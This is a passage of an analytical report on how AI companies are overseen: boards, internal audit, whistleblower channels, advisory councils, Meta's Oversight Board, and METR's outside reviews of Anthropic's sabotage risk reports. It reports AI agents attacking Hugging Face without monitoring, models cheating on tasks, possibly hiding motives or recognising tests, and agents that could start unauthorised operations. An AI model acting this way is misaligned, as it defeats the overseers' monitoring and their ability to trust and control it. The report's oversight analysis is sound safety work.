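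An outside reviewer would have had plenty to examine. Mowshowitz's summary of the report covers training that put pressure on models' written reasoning and an incident in which unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources. He also notes that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one evaluation, and that the company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to check its past records. He was still impressed by how much Anthropic had chosen to disclose. The report did include a review by Claude, which raised doubts about some of the evidence, but Claude is Anthropic's own product, so this was not an outside review.

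The right to request a review is valuable mainly because it lets someone other than Anthropic's management decide when an outsider should check the company's argument. The trustees have more reason to use it when a report admits several failures. They may have had good reasons for not doing so. Perhaps they were satisfied with the evidence they had seen, or thought other outside work would cover the same ground.

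### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind has published less about its internal bodies. Its safety framework lists the Responsibility and Safety Council and the AGI Safety Council among the groups that may review and approve the company's response when a model reaches a danger threshold. The company has said that two of its executives, Lila Ibrahim and Helen King, lead the first council, and that its co-founder Shane Legg leads the second. All three are senior enough to stop a project, but they also help run the organisation whose projects they review.

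*AGI labs need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes another body, an interdisciplinary committee that oversees the company's human rights policy. The committee played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures. This is a useful precedent for reviewing a model before release, although AlphaFold was a scientific tool and the decision probably involved less commercial pressure than a chatbot launch would.

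### How Microsoft bypassed a joint safety board

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor at the time, once had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models before the public used them. In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's prior approval.

The public learned of this in June 2024, when the New York Times reported claims by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Microsoft first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. It then confirmed that some results had come from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand but had approved it later.

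The incident came up again at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in 2026. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified that the model had not posed a huge risk. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she thought the company still needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". OpenAI's lawyers got her to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company xAI. That may be true, but the comparison does not address her point about following procedures. Courthouse News reported that former directors had also raised concerns about OpenAI's safety processes.

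Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, also alleged that Altman had released a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. An expert witness, David Schizer, said a board could not accept such conduct, but Piedmont Exedra noted that he was assuming Molo's facts for the sake of argument.

The test in India caused no known disaster, and a board that approved it afterwards may have found nothing wrong. But a team in a hurry has little reason to wait for approval if it can launch first and ask later. The company would need to prevent engineers from switching on a new model without the board's approval, or ensure that directors find out quickly when someone bypasses the board. Outsiders learned of the Indian test from a former employee about a year and a half later.

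### Internal audit

Most directors work part-time and get much of their information from the executives they supervise. Schuett gives the example of a head of research whose career would benefit from a release and who therefore plays down its risks. To help the board learn about such risks, he proposes that AI companies adopt internal audit, a standard practice in banks, airlines and large technology firms.

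Schuett uses "internal audit" to mean a permanent team that continually assesses how well the company manages its risks. Its head, the chief audit executive, reports to the board's audit committee, and senior management cannot interfere with the team's work. Internal auditors check the company's methods for assessing risk rather than estimating the danger of a particular model themselves. For example, a chief risk officer might tell the board that a model is safe to release, and the auditors would then tell the board whether the method behind that conclusion was sound.

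The Hugging Face attack shows where such a team might help. OpenAI had emphasised the importance of monitoring AI systems inside the company, but later acknowledged that the monitors that read models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". Without having to predict the attack, an auditor could have compared the company's stated policy with a list of the tests under way, found the gap and reported it to the board.

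Internal auditors can see sensitive research that a company might not show outsiders. They also work all year, while outside auditors usually examine the company at one point in time. Schuett wants AI companies to have both. He reports a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, in which 86% agreed that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should have an internal audit team. In 2023 he found no public sign of one at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, although Google's parent company, Alphabet, had one.

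The survey shows that the idea is popular, but Schuett acknowledges there is little empirical evidence that it works. Audit teams cost money and slow work down, and a team that lacks skill or courage will miss problems. The best supporting evidence covered so far is probably Griffin and Tang's comparison of two teams inside a rating agency. But internal auditors are still employees, so to avoid Boeing's difficulties a board would have to control their pay and dismissal as well as receive their reports.

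### Scoring the companies' written commitments

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) examined how far AI companies had committed themselves to checks of this kind. It compared the safety frameworks of 12 companies with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The comparison used 65 weighted criteria, which covered identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. The researchers recorded a score, supporting quotations and their reasoning for each company on each criterion.

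| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Highest overall score (Anthropic) | 34% |
| Median overall score | 18% |
| Lowest overall score (Cohere) | 8% |
| Score of a company that copied the best practice in the group on every criterion | 54% |
| Companies that scored zero on internal audit | 7 of 12 |
| Median score for having an executive risk officer | 0% |

Anthropic was the only company that described something like an executive risk officer in detail, and it scored 75% on that criterion. The gap between the median and the best existing practice was widest in governance, where a company could raise its score from 20% to 75% by copying its peers. Companies could therefore make much of the improvement without new research. Stelling and colleagues also found that most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and didn't make clear who had the final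 say.

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study. The scores also measure what companies wrote down, and actual practice can be better or worse. For example, Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI had not updated its framework since April 2025, so it did not mention the committee's power to require safeguards, which the attorneys general had secured that October. Someone who read only the framework would underestimate the committee. A company could also score well for a safeguard that its staff ignore.

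### Channels for employees

Employees often know about a problem before any committee does. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives, who were also responsible for the schedule, replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) saw the messages and describe them in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The employees, who spoke anonymously, said no new security measures followed.

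OpenAI had earlier discouraged departing employees from criticising it. In May 2024 Vox reported that the company had asked them to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The company then released most former employees from the promise. Even if OpenAI never carried out the threat, it could have kept employees quiet when their shares made up most of their wealth.

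Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns. It also let employees anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, with protection from retaliation. Reports about the officer's own conduct could go to the board. That exception is sensible, but the officer also helped decide whether models were safe to release, so an employee who thought a decision was wrong might have to report it to one of the people who had made it.

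California gave some of these protections legal force in SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026. It bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company about a serious danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. They must pass reports to their directors every quarter, so a warning could reach the board even if an executive would prefer to ignore it.

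The protection against retaliation covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another role who notices a problem may not qualify. The employee also needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An employee who worries that monitoring is inadequate might not meet that test until something has gone wrong. The law also does not protect an employee who goes to the press instead.

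Employers and employees can also disagree about why someone was fired. When OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026, it said they had mishandled sensitive information and denied that their safety concerns played a part (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*).

### A hotline or an ombudsman

In *Why we need an AI safety hotline* (MIT Technology Review, 2024), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier argued that employees who are worried but not sure that anything is wrong need somewhere informal to go before they decide whether to make a formal report. Under his proposal, they could describe the problem in confidence to an independent expert, who would help them judge how serious it was.

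Formal channels work best for someone who already has evidence of a breach. A hotline would also help someone who has noticed something odd but fears looking foolish or damaging their career. An expert could reassure the caller that a strange result was harmless or explain which details would make a report more convincing. Because the hotline would be outside the company, employees might also trust it more than Boeing's staff trusted Boeing's confidential portal.

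However, the expert would hear only the caller's side and could not inspect the model or question anyone else. Employees would also need to know how much they could say without breaking their confidentiality agreements. A hotline could respect those agreements by discussing problems in general terms, but its advice would then be less precise. The public would learn more only if callers later reported their concerns or the hotline published anonymous summaries.

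An ombudsman with access to the company could follow up on a call. With the access Zagoria had at the Washington Post, an ombudsman could have asked OpenAI's executives what they had done about the two employees' emails, and published the answer if they had done nothing. The company would have to agree to this access and to publication without its approval, or the position could end up like the one at CBS News.

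## Advisory councils set up by technology companies

An employee who doubts a company's safety claims might also take the matter to its advisory council, if it has one. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) lists hearing such concerns among six jobs that such a body could do at an AI company. The others are overseeing model releases, helping assess risks, checking how the company manages them, interpreting its ethical principles and advising its directors. Most of the councils with a public record worked on other subjects, such as police equipment, health data and online speech. Several ended badly, partly because of the terms on which companies set them up.

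### The terms that matter

Companies usually choose a council's first members. Schuett and colleagues would let the council choose later members, since a company that fills every vacancy can gradually change the council's direction. They think removing a member should require a special majority and a serious reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct. They also think no one should lose a seat over a decision the company disliked.

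A council can influence only the decisions it hears about in time. Axon, which makes Tasers and other police equipment, held two official meetings a year with its ethics board, and Google planned four a year for its council. An AI developer could easily announce and release a model between two such meetings. A council that can meet only when the company asks cannot respond to an emergency. However often it meets, a council relies on what the company tells it, and the company may leave things out or bury them in long documents. Schuett and colleagues suggest that members get to know a few trusted employees and cross-check what they hear.

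A company can also use funding to put pressure on its council. The council needs money to pay its members and commission outside experts, and a company that provides it year by year can threaten to stop. Schuett and colleagues prefer an indirect arrangement, such as a trust that the company funds several years in advance.

Most councils can only advise. A company can, however, sign a contract that makes a council's decisions binding and sets out when the company may override them. The contract might, for example, let the directors overrule the council only by a majority as large as the council's own. The council still could not force the company to obey, because the worst legal consequence would be liability for breach of contract. Schuett and colleagues expected many companies to refuse even this, and in 2023 the only board they knew of with binding powers was Meta's.

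### Four councils that did not last

DeepMind Health, the medical arm of the AI company DeepMind, had an Independent Review Panel from 2016 to 2018. The panel had a budget and published reports freely, so it was better equipped than most advisory councils, but it had no say in whether it would continue. It ended when DeepMind's owner, Google, took over the health team in a reorganisation.

In 2019 Google announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council and planned to publish a summary of its discussions. Two of the appointments were controversial, and Google employees petitioned to remove those members. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned on Twitter in protest at how Google had set up the council. Google cancelled it a week after the announcement. Schuett and colleagues conclude that people with enough time and expertise, probably a special committee, should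 choose the first members of a company's council.

Axon's AI and Policing Technologies Ethics Board lasted three years and published two annual reports. Its 11 members had plenty of expertise, and the Policing Project, an outside organisation, did research for the board and drafted its reports. Axon was still able to announce in June 2022, without consulting the board, that it would develop drones armed with Tasers for use in schools. Nine members then resigned, including Miles Brundage, later the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*.

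Twitter dissolved its Trust and Safety Council in December 2022, less than two months after Elon Musk bought the company. The council had brought together about 100 outside organisations and was well regarded, but a new owner who did not want its advice could still close it.

### How Meta's Oversight Board works

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, founded its Oversight Board in 2020. Fortune (2025) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, created it in response to growing criticism in the United States. Users can appeal to the Board when they disagree with Meta's decision to remove a post or leave it up, and Meta can also refer difficult cases to the Board.

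Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take back money it has already paid in. The trust funds a separate company, which is managed by trustees whom Meta appoints. The trustees appoint the Board's members, who work under contract to the company. Schuett and colleagues report that the Board had an annual budget of $20 million in its early years and 22 members in 2023.

Members of Meta's Oversight Board work part-time for a reported six-figure salary. They serve three-year terms that can be renewed twice, so a new member could have up to nine years of income at stake. The Washington Post's later ombudsmen served single terms and had no renewal to lose. But a committee of the Board proposes new members and recommends whether existing ones should stay, so Meta's managers have less opportunity to reward leniency than Boeing's managers had.

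In September 2026, the Oversight Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up an AI-generated video that imitated a Scottish councillor's face and voice, making him appear to say something about refugees that he never said. Meta had left the video up because none of its trusted partners had flagged it and because Meta did not think it directly interfered with voting. It had not labelled the video as AI-generated because the uploader had not said so. The Board found that the video contained hate speech against refugees, according to its *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*. Meta then said it would take the video down, according to Infostart's *Hamis AI-videók* (2026).

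The other video ridiculed a Muslim campaigner by altering a television interview in which she had talked about menstrual health education. Meta had automatically closed a complaint about it and the appeal that followed. The Board ordered Meta to remove this video too.

These orders were binding, but each covered only a particular video. To deal with future fakes, Meta would have to change its rules, and the Board can only recommend such changes. *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Board made nine recommendations, including that Meta should use signs of AI manipulation to decide which complaints to examine first. Meta had 60 days to respond and could reject the recommendations.

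### How much of the Board's advice Meta follows

Over five years, the Oversight Board made more than 300 recommendations and Meta carried out 75% of them, according to Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* (2026). That would be at least 225 changes, far more than any public editor of the New York Times could cite. Meta has also agreed to respond publicly to the Board's recommendations, so the Board can publicly ask about those Meta has not carried out.

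The percentage of the Oversight Board's recommendations that Meta accepts gives a minor change of wording the same weight as a costly change to how Meta ranks or removes posts. It can also rise if the Board learns which proposals Meta is likely to accept and makes more of them. Meta might have made some of the changes anyway. A better measure would be how many recommendations Meta accepted at each level of cost and importance.

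The most important policy change of those years came from Zuckerberg rather than the Board. In January 2025 he ended Meta's fact-checking programme in the United States and replaced it with "community notes", which users write and rate. He also relaxed the rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity, arguing that earlier moderation had produced "too much censorship". The Board could still rule on posts under the new rules, but it could not veto the rules. That April it rebuked Meta for acting "hastily", according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*.

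By September 2026 Meta was planning to test community notes in 16 Latin American countries. The Board saw advantages for free expression but warned of risks, according to FinanzNachrichten (2026). It had continued to comment on the policy for more than a year after losing the original argument, though it had no power to stop it.

A council with similar powers at an AI developer might get the company to correct a particular harmful chatbot answer, but it could not delay the release of the model that produced it. Most safety claims concern the whole model.

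### The Board's funding and its possible move into AI

In 2024 Meta promised the Oversight Board at least $30 million a year for three years. In April 2026 Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly that year and had signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028. According to the article, Meta had also told members that it might stop funding the Board after 2028, and the Board's staff expected another round of layoffs.

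On 28 May the Board announced that Meta would add $13 million to the trust to keep it running through 2028. Co-chair Paolo Carozza said in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding* that Meta had also renewed its commitments to refer difficult cases, consult the Board on broad policy questions and respond publicly to its recommendations. This funding is less than half of what Meta promised in 2024 for a single year, although it comes on top of earlier payments.

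The trust protects the Board from a sudden closure like the one at Twitter, but it gives the Board no claim to future payments, which the Board's leaders must negotiate with the company they judge. Platformer attributed Meta's possible withdrawal to budget pressures and changing priorities, and there is no public evidence that Meta was punishing the Board for its criticism. But members who want the Board to survive beyond 2028 have a reason to consider how Meta will react to their next decision.

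Other clients would make the Board less dependent on Meta. Its members have argued that their years of work on Meta's rules qualify them to advise companies that make generative AI. Quartz (2026) reported in May that the Board was talking with Meta about its future role in AI governance, and that it was still unclear whether Meta would allow such an expansion. Schuett and colleagues also see advantages in an outside board that serves several companies, because the board could build expertise and the companies could share its costs.

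The Board would need new skills to judge whether a model could help someone make a weapon or was hiding its intentions. Its experience with the deepfake cases is more relevant to how people misuse AI on social networks. The Board would also need much deeper access than it needs to judge a disputed post, which anyone can usually read.

### OpenAI's council on well-being

On 14 October 2025 OpenAI announced a council of researchers in psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction to advise it on healthy uses of its products. OpenAI promised regular check-ins and recurring meetings, but stated that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make" (*Expert Council on Well-Being and AI*, 2025). The council is much weaker than Meta's Board in most of the respects that Schuett and colleagues discuss.

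| | Meta's Oversight Board | OpenAI's well-being council |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses members | Trustees whom Meta appoints, after proposals from the Board | OpenAI |
| When the company consults it | On difficult cases and some broad policies; users can also appeal | At regular meetings, with no stated duty to consult before a launch |
| What the public sees | The Board's decisions and recommendations, and Meta's replies | What OpenAI decides to share |
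| Where the money comes from | A trust that Meta funds | No separate fund announced |
| What binds the company | Rulings on individual cases | Nothing |

Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for adults. The timing frustrated some OpenAI staff, whom he had not warned, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.

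According to people familiar with the meeting cited in a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times republished as *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, OpenAI told its advisory council in January 2026 that it was going ahead with the plan to allow X-rated conversations despite the members' earlier reservations. The members objected unanimously and angrily, warning that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would find ways to access the feature. One member feared that OpenAI would create a "sexy suicide coach".

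At one point, OpenAI's system for estimating users' ages had mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. ChatGPT had around 100 million users under 18 each week, so at that rate about 12 million of them could have passed as adults. OpenAI said that its system performed about as well as others in the industry and that no such system would be foolproof.

In early March OpenAI postponed its planned erotic chatbot, saying it was prioritizing other products but still intended to release the chatbot. Later that month it put the plan on hold indefinitely. A spokesperson said the company wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before making any decision, according to Business Today's *OpenAI shelves erotic chatbot plans indefinitely amid safety fears, investor pushback*.

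It is hard to tell how much the council contributed. It objected unanimously in January, and OpenAI kept the plan. By late March employees and investors had objected too, engineers were having trouble training a model to produce only the permitted kinds of erotica, and the company was concentrating on productivity tools before a possible stock market listing. The council's warning may have strengthened the case of people inside OpenAI who agreed with it. Press reports may also have helped by making the warning public, but the council had no authority to publish its objection itself, and the public learned of it only because someone talked to a journalist.

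The council's membership is also hard to follow. Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council* reported eight members at launch, including people from Stanford and Oxford. By June 2026 OpenAI's page listed six, none of them from either university, and gave no reason for the change. The missing members may have left because they were busy or disagreed with the company.

### What resignation can achieve

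Members of a council that can neither publish nor block anything can still resign. When nine members of Axon's ethics board resigned together, the public learned that the company had announced an armed drone for schools without consulting the board. Axon paused the project within days of announcing it. The plan had also drawn wide criticism from outside the company, so the members' objections were not the only pressure on Axon.

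By resigning, the nine also gave up their access, so they could not examine Axon's next product. Late in 2022 the company set up a replacement, the Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, which comments on only some of Axon's products and concentrates on ethics and racial equity. Acquisti had even less to tell the public when he resigned from Google's council, because it had not yet begun its work.

A threat to resign can be more useful than a resignation, since members can repeat it as long as they stay. The threat works only if the company believes it and would suffer from their departure. Axon paid its council members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, so a member who attended both yearly meetings received $15,000 plus travel expenses. Most people with another job could afford to give that up, whereas a member of Meta's Oversight Board would lose a six-figure income. A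 company also has less to fear from one resignation than from nine at once, because it can attribute a single resignation to a personal disagreement.

Resignations can also make a council more lenient. Suppose an 11-member council opposes a product by six votes to five, and four of the six opponents resign in protest. The remaining members would support the product by five votes to two. If the company chooses the replacements, it can preserve that majority.

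Members are likely to save resignation for the worst disputes, so outsiders do not hear about the others. Nor can outsiders tell whether a member who stays is satisfied, has lost an argument or hopes to win the next one. Members of Meta's Oversight Board have less need to resign because they can criticise the company without losing their positions. In October 2026 its co-chairs published a statement on Meta's handling of an Instagram account called "No Kings" and on the coming elections in Brazil and elsewhere (Oversight Board, 2026).

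### The case for private advice

Companies can reasonably argue that they get franker advice in private. An executive may be willing to show advisers an unfinished product if their first reactions will not appear in the news. Advisers can mention a vague worry without defending it in public, and can change their minds later. If every comment might be published, the company's lawyers would want to approve what the council sees, and advisers might avoid saying anything they could not prove.

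OpenAI's work on parental controls is an example of private advice influencing a product. Before it set up its advisory council, the company consulted several of the future members individually about which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. OpenAI says their feedback shaped the tone of the messages, but no one else has described its effect. The advice came early, when it was easy to follow, and following it did not require the company to give up a product.

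The January meeting gives less support to the companies' argument. The members were very frank, but OpenAI had already decided to go ahead. Privacy made it easier for the company to ignore them, because at first nobody outside knew about their advice.

A council can keep its discussions private and still publish its conclusions. Meta's Board, for example, publishes its decisions but not the minutes of its meetings. An AI company could likewise keep its advisers' early comments private and agree in advance to disclose any formal objection it overrules, with its reasons. Under such a rule, OpenAI itself would have had to tell the public that its advisers had unanimously opposed adult mode.

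## Outside reviews that AI companies have invited

OpenAI's advisers on well-being had no authority to publish their objection to adult mode. METR has published long lists of objections to safety claims after companies showed it confidential evidence. Its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are detailed enough for readers to trace what METR asked for, what it received and what Anthropic changed in response.

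### The 2025 review from start to finish

The official review of Anthropic's first report on sabotage risk began on 20 August 2025, when Anthropic sent a small METR team a draft with its proposed redactions. A few METR staff had already commented informally on earlier drafts. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. Anthropic also sent the team a draft of its internal review and let METR talk to Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models, about an early version of Opus 4.

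METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform at any point in its training and that METR knew about every tool or setting needed to get the model's best performance. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. Anthropic completed the checklist, but METR could not publish the answers. To help METR find people to interview, Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack and allowed METR to contact other employees privately.

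METR asked for more detail on monitors, effective compute and training pressure, and followed up on a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of the model. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the evidence behind it. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of breaches of its safety policy related to sabotage. METR considered testing the monitors on its own collection of recorded misbehaviour, but these examples differed too much from what the monitors were meant to detect.

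Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered whether Anthropic had given its real reasons for them, whether they struck a fair balance with the public's interest, and whether the redacted material mattered to any disagreement. The redactions covered Anthropic's data filtering, training methods, changes between model generations and internal research. METR found them reasonable, but recommended that Anthropic summarise the redacted evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model. The public version then disclosed that METR had received an estimate of the growth in effective compute, but did not give the figure.

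METR received the last version on 26 October and published its review two days later. It agreed that the risk was very low but raised three objections it considered significant, meaning that each created real uncertainty about a claim without overturning the main conclusion.

Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not hide a dangerous motive, because it would have to plan the deception without writing down its reasoning, but METR thought training might have taught the model to hide such a motive by habit, without planning. METR thought training might also have taught Opus 4 to recognise tests and behave well in them, which would weaken the evidence from Anthropic's audit of its behaviour. METR also wanted to know how Anthropic had judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data, which existing models might be able to do if Anthropic took no precautions.

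The minor objections were often about weak inferences. For example, Anthropic had treated how easily people could trick Opus 4 into misbehaving as evidence that the model could not carry out complex plans. METR thought this vulnerability showed almost nothing about the model's abilities.

Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with METR's review and the internal one but did not endorse every concern. They thought more discussion could have resolved some of the disagreements, but chose to publish rather than wait.

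### How Anthropic revised its reports

In 2026 METR reviewed two more of Anthropic's arguments and wrote two versions of each review. One version covered Anthropic's text as METR first received it, and the other took account of revisions. METR (2026) recommended that readers start with the first version, which keeps criticism that the company has since answered. The table shows the number of objections in each version and METR's totals for its 2025 review.

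| METR's review | Objections before revision | Objections after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | 6 significant, 17 minor | 3 significant, 9 minor |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | 8 significant, 15 minor | 6 significant, 9 minor |
| Section on automated research, May 2026 | 5 significant, 4 minor | 4 significant, 3 minor |

In all three cases, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about the risk. It did so in its final 2025 review and both before and after the 2026 revisions.

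METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes two objections that METR dropped after Anthropic revised the report. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to have dangerous goals, mainly by considering the incentives in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. METR objected that such goals might also come from other stages of training. When it dropped this objection, METR moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim. The other objection was that Anthropic had not spelled out which abilities a model would need to commit sabotage.

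Most of the significant objections that remained after Anthropic revised the report called for new experiments. METR expected Opus 4.6 to recognise that many of Anthropic's test scenarios were artificial, and wanted Anthropic to measure how often this happened and how it affected the model's behaviour. It also wanted stronger tests of whether the model could reason in ways that people reading its text would not notice. Anthropic could not have met either request by rewording the report in the week before it sent METR the revision.

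One of METR's remaining objections would have taken much less work to address. METR wanted Anthropic to state, as it had in 2025, that its argument assumed no other major AI developer used Claude on a large scale. Another developer might have weaker safeguards, which would give the model more opportunities for sabotage. METR did not explain why Anthropic had left out this assumption.

Some of the most useful information came from private correspondence. Anthropic told METR that its experiments with a test of covert sabotage had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 would probably score lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's skill at sabotage, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected errors.

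In its own tests of how long a task the models could complete, METR also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR used different equipment and checks for the two models. But the cheating gave METR a reason to doubt that Anthropic's assessment had found every kind of misbehaviour.

### A survey of 16 employees

METR's criticism was harsher in May. In a separate risk report, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It reasoned that the model could not yet replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and that automation in AI research would give early warning of automation in other fields. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees.

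The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace such a researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely", defined as a chance below 1%, for a claim of very low risk.

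Five employees did not choose "unlikely" at first; three thought the replacement was likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR warned that people might feel pressure to lower their estimates in such a conversation, especially because Anthropic had not followed up with the other employees in the same way. METR had no particular reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

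In March METR wrote that all five had changed their answers. By May Anthropic had told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. An accurate summary would have been that 15 employees thought the chance was below 50% and one gave no direct answer. METR repeated Anthropic's mistake in its first review and caught it in the second, when it looked at the survey more closely.

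METR also criticised the argument itself, because progress could accelerate dramatically without the full automation that Anthropic had tried to rule out. For example, AI systems might run all the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of the research.

METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion, and said it would probably have disagreed with that conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field during months of public use. The March review had also relied partly on public experience with the model. In both cases, METR's agreement would have been weaker before the release, when a customer or regulator might most have wanted it.

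In May, METR expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer and to describe the software improvements as "modest". METR kept its objections to the survey's design and to the broader argument, because revisions this small could not resolve them.

### Whether any decision changed

METR recorded no release that Anthropic delayed or cancelled because of these reviews, and the timing made a delay or cancellation unlikely. Opus 4.6 was already on sale when Anthropic published its sabotage report, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) dates to 10 February. METR's official review began the next day, and the review of the section on automated research began on 6 March.

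The best evidence that outside review has a practical effect comes from the 2025 pilot. Bowman and colleagues credited the drafting process and both sets of reviewers with substantial revisions to Anthropic's account of how sabotage might happen, and with supporting changes in training meant to make models' reasoning easier to monitor. Because the internal team took part in the same process, we cannot tell how much of the change METR caused.

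Other recommendations would have required Anthropic to do more than change its wording. In March, METR suggested extending the automated monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from about 10% to nearly 100%. Outsiders could judge METR's influence better from a good record of whether a company follows such recommendations than from the number of objections METR withdrew.

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's 2026 reviews but did not. It let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, so readers could have noticed if none appeared. During Anthropic's check of the March review, METR reworded one minor objection to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from its predecessor. For future reviews, METR wants companies to be able to redact sensitive information but not to block a whole review.

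### The Frontier Risk Report

In the reviews of Anthropic, METR responded to arguments the company had written about itself. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI itself. It examined whether AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) used inside these companies could start running without human knowledge or permission.

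The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning text, and to confidential information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their confidential information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report that did not require their approval. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

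METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. It expected this limit to weaken substantially in the following months, and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026.

Companies often use models internally before releasing them, so a review held during a fixed window can cover models that a review tied to a product launch would reach only later. A fixed window also makes it harder for a company to time the review for when it has only a weak model to show. METR wrote the public text, so no company could soften the overall conclusion.

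However, until a company approved the use of its confidential information, it could have left the project without public notice. Readers know that four companies stayed, but not whether any others joined and then withdrew. By the reasoning in Milgrom's model, outsiders can hold a company's absence against it only if they know that it had something to disclose.

METR was unusually open about how its need for good relations with the companies had affected its work. It accepted some redactions with little resistance and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and did not think important to the assessment. METR stood by its conclusions, and leaving out a poorly supported claim is often good practice. But a customer choosing between the four companies would have wanted the comparisons.

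### Six days at OpenAI

In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, published an investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say they worked on OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

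OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. It supplied about 285 transcripts of individual agents' actions, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out gaps in the evidence, and OpenAI invited them back twice. By the third visit, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, which they estimated covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on a message board the agents had used to coordinate. They also had 1.2 million entries from the board and had spoken to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

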